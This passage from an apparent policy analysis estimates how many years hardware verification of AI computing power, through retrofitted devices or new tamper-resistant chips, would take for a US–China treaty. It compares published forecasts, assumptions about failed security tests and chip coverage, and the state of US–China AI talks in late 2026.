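| CNAS, Jan 2024 | Hardened chips | State, covert or overt | Chipmakers begin | Development finished | 1.5–4 | Chipmakers |
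| Scher and Thiergart, Nov 2024 | New, more secure chips | State, mostly covert | Emergency effort begins | Enough chips made to matter | 2–5 | Governments and industry |
| Petrie and Aarne, Apr 2025 | Retrofitted flexHEG | State, covert | Large research effort begins | Deployment, coverage unstated | 2–4 | Outside team, with industry help |
| Petrie and Aarne, Apr 2025 | FlexHEG inside new chips | State, covert or overt | Chipmakers begin | Old chips stop mattering | 3.7–7.9 | Chipmakers |
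| Harack and colleagues, Jul 2025 | Monitoring from outside the chip | State | Serious effort begins | Sturdy systems cover more computing | 1–3 | Governments |
| Ammann and Dalrymple, after Apr 2025 | FlexHEG prototype | Not specified | Funding begins | Readiness level 5 or 6 | 3 | Independent teams |
| Scher and colleagues, Nov 2025 | Retrofit | State, covert | Work begins | Installation finished | 3–7 | Not specified |
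| Scher and colleagues, Nov 2025 | New chips | State, covert | Work begins | Old chips replaced | 6–9 | Not specified |
| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, early 2026 | Tamper-evident retrofit with inspections | State, covert | Early 2026 | Major data centres covered | 3–8 | Chipmakers and small firms |
| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, early 2026 | Tamper-proof chips | State, overt | Early 2026 | Major data centres covered | 6–12 | Chipmakers |
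| Ansari, Apr 2026 | On-chip mechanisms for a treaty | State, covert | Development begins | Chips deployed | 6–8+ | Chipmakers |
| *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A*, Jul 2026 | Verification for a US–China deal | State | Not specified | Development finished | 1–2 | Not specified |

The RAND study and Cankaya's design have no rows because neither came with a forecast.

### From January 2027 to nine-tenths of frontier computing

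Assume the American and Chinese governments jointly decide to go ahead in January 2027 and work begins that month. The clock stops when verification equipment covers nine-tenths of the world's frontier computing power and has survived an attack by each side's experts. Petrie and Aarne stop counting at roughly the same point, when old chips hold between 4% and 11% of the total.

Most of the forecasts stop sooner, so the next table adds time to them, and all of that added time is an assumption. For retrofits, if the forecast stops short of full installation, the table adds the one to two years that Scher and colleagues allow for installation. For new chips that exist only as designs, it adds the 2.7 to 3.9 years that Petrie and Aarne allow for old chips to lose their importance. It adds no time for the expert attack, on the generous assumption that the attack happens during installation and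 the equipment passes the first time.

| Estimate | Stated years | Added years (assumption) | Total | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Added to existing machines** | | | | |
| *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* | 1–2 | 1–2 | 2–4 | Jan 2029 to Jan 2031 |
| Harack and colleagues | 1–3 | 1–2 | 2–5 | Jan 2029 to Jan 2032 |
| Petrie and Aarne | 2–4 | 1 | 3–5 | Jan 2030 to Jan 2032 |
| Scher and colleagues | 3–7 | 0 | 3–7 | Jan 2030 to Jan 2034 |
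| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* | 3–8 | 0 | 3–8 | Jan 2030 to Jan 2035 |
| **Built into new chips** | | | | |
| Scher and Thiergart | 2–5 | 1.7–2.9 | 3.7–7.9 | Sep 2030 to late 2034 |
| Petrie and Aarne | 3.7–7.9 | 0 | 3.7–7.9 | Sep 2030 to late 2034 |
| CNAS | 1.5–4 | 2.7–3.9 | 4.2–7.9 | Mar 2031 to late 2034 |
| Ansari | 6–8+ | 0 | 6–8+ | Jan 2033 to Jan 2035 or later |
| Scher and colleagues | 6–9 | 0 | 6–9 | Jan 2033 to Jan 2036 |
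| Ammann and Dalrymple | 3 | 3.7–7.9 | 6.7–10.9 | Sep 2033 to late 2037 |
| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* | 6–12 | 0 | 6–12 | Jan 2033 to Jan 2039 |

Scher and Thiergart already allow at least a year for making chips, so the addition to their row is the usual wait minus one year. Petrie and Aarne include deployment in their retrofit estimate but don't specify its extent, so the added year is a guess at how long finishing would take. The addition to the prototype row is based on the assumption that chipmakers wait for the prototype before they start.

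The table leaves out the CNAS forecast for firmware because a licence check that a state can break cannot verify a treaty against a cheating state, however early it is ready. The Oxford row also leaves out the neutral data centre, which has no estimated date.

All five forecasts for existing machines include the period three to four years after the decision, which would be January 2030 to January 2031. All seven for new chips include the period 6.7 to 7.9 years after it, or September 2033 to late 2034. Forecasters therefore disagree much less about each route than their published numbers suggest, and much of the remaining difference in the estimates is between the two routes.

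Aarne or Scher co-wrote the studies behind seven of the twelve rows, and three more rows use development times from CNAS. Adding the same waiting period to several rows also pulled their estimates closer together.

### Three sums

The simplest cases are a fast retrofit, new chips that pass their test, and new chips that fail it once.

| Step | Retrofit | New chips | New chips, one failed test |
|---|---|---|---|
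| First design | 1–2 years | 1–4 years | 1–4 years |
| Second design | none | none | 1–4 years (assumption) |
| Production and installation | 1 year (assumption) | during the wait | during the wait |
| Wait for old chips to stop mattering | none | 2.7–3.9 years | 2.7–3.9 years |
| Total | 2–3 years | 3.7–7.9 years | 4.7–11.9 years |
| Ready | Jan 2029 to Jan 2030 | Sep 2030 to late 2034 | Sep 2031 to late 2038 |

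The retrofit's design time has some support beyond Plan A. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version of a flexHEG in less than two years, then add it to existing chips. The estimate of one year for production and installation is much weaker. To cover nine-tenths of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count in that year, crews would have to equip about 50,000 chips a day. They would need devices from the first day, and owners would already have to have declared their chips.

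Much of the retrofit's speed comes from overlapping its stages. If each group waited for the previous one to finish, the design, attack, production and installation would take four to six years.

| Step | Years | What it can overlap with |
|---|---|---|
| Register the chips and begin inspections | Under 1 | Everything else |
| Design the device | 1–2 | Registration, and attacks on individual parts |
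| Attack the complete device | 1 (assumption) | Production, at some risk |
| Produce the devices | 1 (assumption) | The attack and the installation |
| Install them | 1–2 | Production, once the first devices arrive |

Another team could build the mutually trusted cluster during the design work, while diplomats agreed on how to investigate faults.

Starting production before the attack ends risks having to pay much of the extra cost of flexHEGs again if a flaw is found late. As a rough guess, Petrie and Aarne put the acceptable extra cost at 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required flexHEGs and 20% with high-level political support. At 20%, adding them to a $1 billion data centre would cost $200 million. Governments in a hurry might accept the risk, but a company probably wouldn't.

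The experts have more time to test new chips. They can attack the first ones off the production line during the 2.7 to 3.9 years it takes older chips to lose their importance, so the test adds no time to the second sum unless they find a serious flaw.

### When the equipment fails its test

A failed test causes the longest delay when the flaw is in the chip itself. Engineers might fix a programming error with an update, or replace a weak enclosure without changing the chip inside it. But if the chip leaks its signing key, they may have to design and manufacture a new chip.

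The third sum assumes that this second design takes as long as the first, one to four years. For any number of failures:

total years = (failed tests + 1) × years per design + wait for old chips

Two failures would give an estimate of 5.7 to 15.9 years. The low end rises slowly because it assumes chipmakers can make each change in a year. Some of Petrie and Aarne's sources say a major change takes three years, in which case even one failure would mean at least 8.7 years.

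The formula also assumes that experts find the flaw before the chips go on sale. If they found it two years after sales began, the total after one failure would rise by two years, to between 6.7 and 13.9 years. Inspectors would also have to retrofit or retire every chip sold in the meantime, along with the older ones.

Nobody knows how often a good design would pass. If each had a 50% chance, engineers would need two designs on average, and at 25% they would need four. At the middle of each range, a design takes 2.5 years and the wait is 3.3 years, so the average totals are 8.3 and 13.3 years. Engineers' chances should improve as they learn from each failure, but the attackers learn too.

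Hardware security modules have a poor record, so it seems prudent to plan for at least one failure. For chips meant to resist a state, 4.7 to 11.9 years is probably a better range than 3.7 to 7.9.

### How many years each assumption is worth

The assumptions below are in order of the most time each could add. The figures overlap, so they don't add up to a total.

| Assumption | Years it can move | Where the figure comes from |
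|---|---|---|
| Political will | No upper limit | Each year without a decision adds at least a year |
| Time for rivals to trust a design neither controls | 0 to decades | The sums allow none; nuclear engineers have spent about three decades |
| Prototype or full coverage | 3.7–7.9 | Chipmakers' work after the prototype |
| Redesign rounds | 1–4 each | One more chip design |
| Meaning of "robust" | 3–4 | Tamper-evident against tamper-proof development |
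| Inspectors allowed or not | 2–4 | MIRI's time for remote location checks, which inspectors could replace |
| Chipmaker cooperation | 1.7–3.9 | A retrofit that fails and has to wait for new chips |
| New chips or retrofit | 2–3 | The two routes in the forecast by Scher and colleagues |

"Robust" and the question of inspectors mostly concern the same years, because a treaty that lets inspectors in can rely on tamper-evident hardware.

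Chipmaker cooperation and the choice of route also overlap, because a retrofit without the chipmaker's cooperation has to wait for new chips. Petrie and Aarne point out that several manufacturers supply the components around an AI chip, so an outside team might be able to work with one of them instead of the chipmaker.

Coverage makes a surprisingly large difference even after the chips are on sale. If nobody removes the old chips, the time to reach a given share of the world's computing power depends on how fast the total grows:

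| Share covered | Total doubles every 10 months | Total grows 1.65-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8 years | 1.4 years |
| 90% | 2.8 years | 4.6 years |
| 98.5% | 5.0 years | 8.4 years |

If "most chips" means half, a minister could announce success years before an inspector who needs 98.5% of them tracked. Even at 98.5%, about 300,000 of today's 20.2 million chips would be untracked, enough for 15 clusters of 20,000. A treaty that needs such high coverage can't wait for old chips to go out of use, so its members would have to retrofit them or switch them off.

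The time needed to build trust is the hardest to estimate. The totals add no time for this because they assume that American and Chinese experts review the design while engineers develop it. Petrie and Aarne wanted a flexHEG to work with different types of AI chips, ideally at short notice, in case countries hadn't prepared together before a treaty.

That flexibility may matter more now. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it could buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own. He thought China was probably "many years behind" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If China does rely on its own chips, Chinese chipmakers as well as Nvidia would have to adapt their designs. Older chips might also stay important for longer in a country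 that can't buy the newest ones.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

A joint decision in January 2027 looks very unlikely. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and to open a communication channel for serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

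The following Tuesday, President Trump said he did not want to work with President Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). By November, the planned dialogue included sharing methods for testing AI systems (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). When the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

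Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. He also said American laboratories had to keep their lead, and the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips that same week. AsiaOne mentions no agreement to limit computing power. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Harack and colleagues rated how well states could verify different kinds of agreement, which makes a rough comparison possible:

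| Subject | Position in late 2026 | Verifiable today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Planned, for testing methods | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | Alert channel agreed | No | Maybe |
| Military AI | Human involvement agreed | Very limited | Limited |
| Computing in data centres | No agreement | No | Yes |

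The match is loose, especially for military AI, because the Oxford rating concerns weapons and the leaders discussed decisions. Still, the two governments have so far chosen subjects where verification is either fairly easy or may stay difficult for years. They have not agreed to limit data-centre computing, where Harack and colleagues expected five years of work to make the greatest difference.

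Better hardware might make a treaty more likely. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* gives a 15% chance that both countries will sign an AI treaty involving hardware verification by 2030. If tamper-evident hardware is available by 2029, the estimate rises to 30%. Governments that paid for the hardware would probably already be more interested in a treaty, which may explain some of the increase.

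In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that verification leaves the hardest bargaining unresolved: which country keeps the lead, who sets the limits and who inspects sites linked to the military. Plan A would give Chinese firms access to algorithms and time to catch up, which he thinks Washington would probably reject. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Bessent's insistence on keeping that lead suggests Friedman is right about Washington, at least for now.

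Delay also makes verification harder. If the world's computing power grows 1.65-fold a year, a decision in January 2029 would leave 2.7 times as much to cover as one in January 2027. Plan A assumes that large-scale computing that nobody can track will become feasible in about ten years, or mid-2036 if counted from July 2026. New chips that took the full 7.9 years would arrive too late if the decision came after about August 2028, even if they passed every test. A three-year retrofit could start as late as mid-2033 and still finish in time.

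### Which disagreements are about facts

Most of the difference between the CNAS and newsletter estimates disappears once both count to the same endpoint. Much of the difference between a quick retrofit and a slow tamper-proof chip also disappears once a treaty specifies whether inspectors may enter. Negotiators have to choose the endpoint and the inspectors' access, since experiments can't settle either.

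Other disagreements are about facts. Engineers could find out what it costs a state to open a sealed server without leaving marks. Chipmakers already know whether they could add a guarantee processor in one year or would need three, though they haven't said publicly. It is harder to establish whether rivals can both trust a complicated chip. Cankaya doubts they can, while the flexHEG designers hope open designs and joint inspections will be enough.

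Those who expect a retrofit within two to four years should lengthen their forecasts if a well-funded team with a chipmaker's help still has no complete device after two years, or if expert attackers repeatedly open and reclose the enclosure without leaving a trace.

Sceptics should shorten their estimates if American and Chinese laboratories each receive several hundred finished devices, attack them for a year with a state's resources, and fail to extract a key or falsify a record undetected. The test needs that many devices because Rohlf objects that a state can ruin several hundred while learning how to defeat them.

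Neither result would address Friedman's doubts. Those would weaken if the two governments appointed engineers to a joint design team and agreed on which military sites its equipment would cover.
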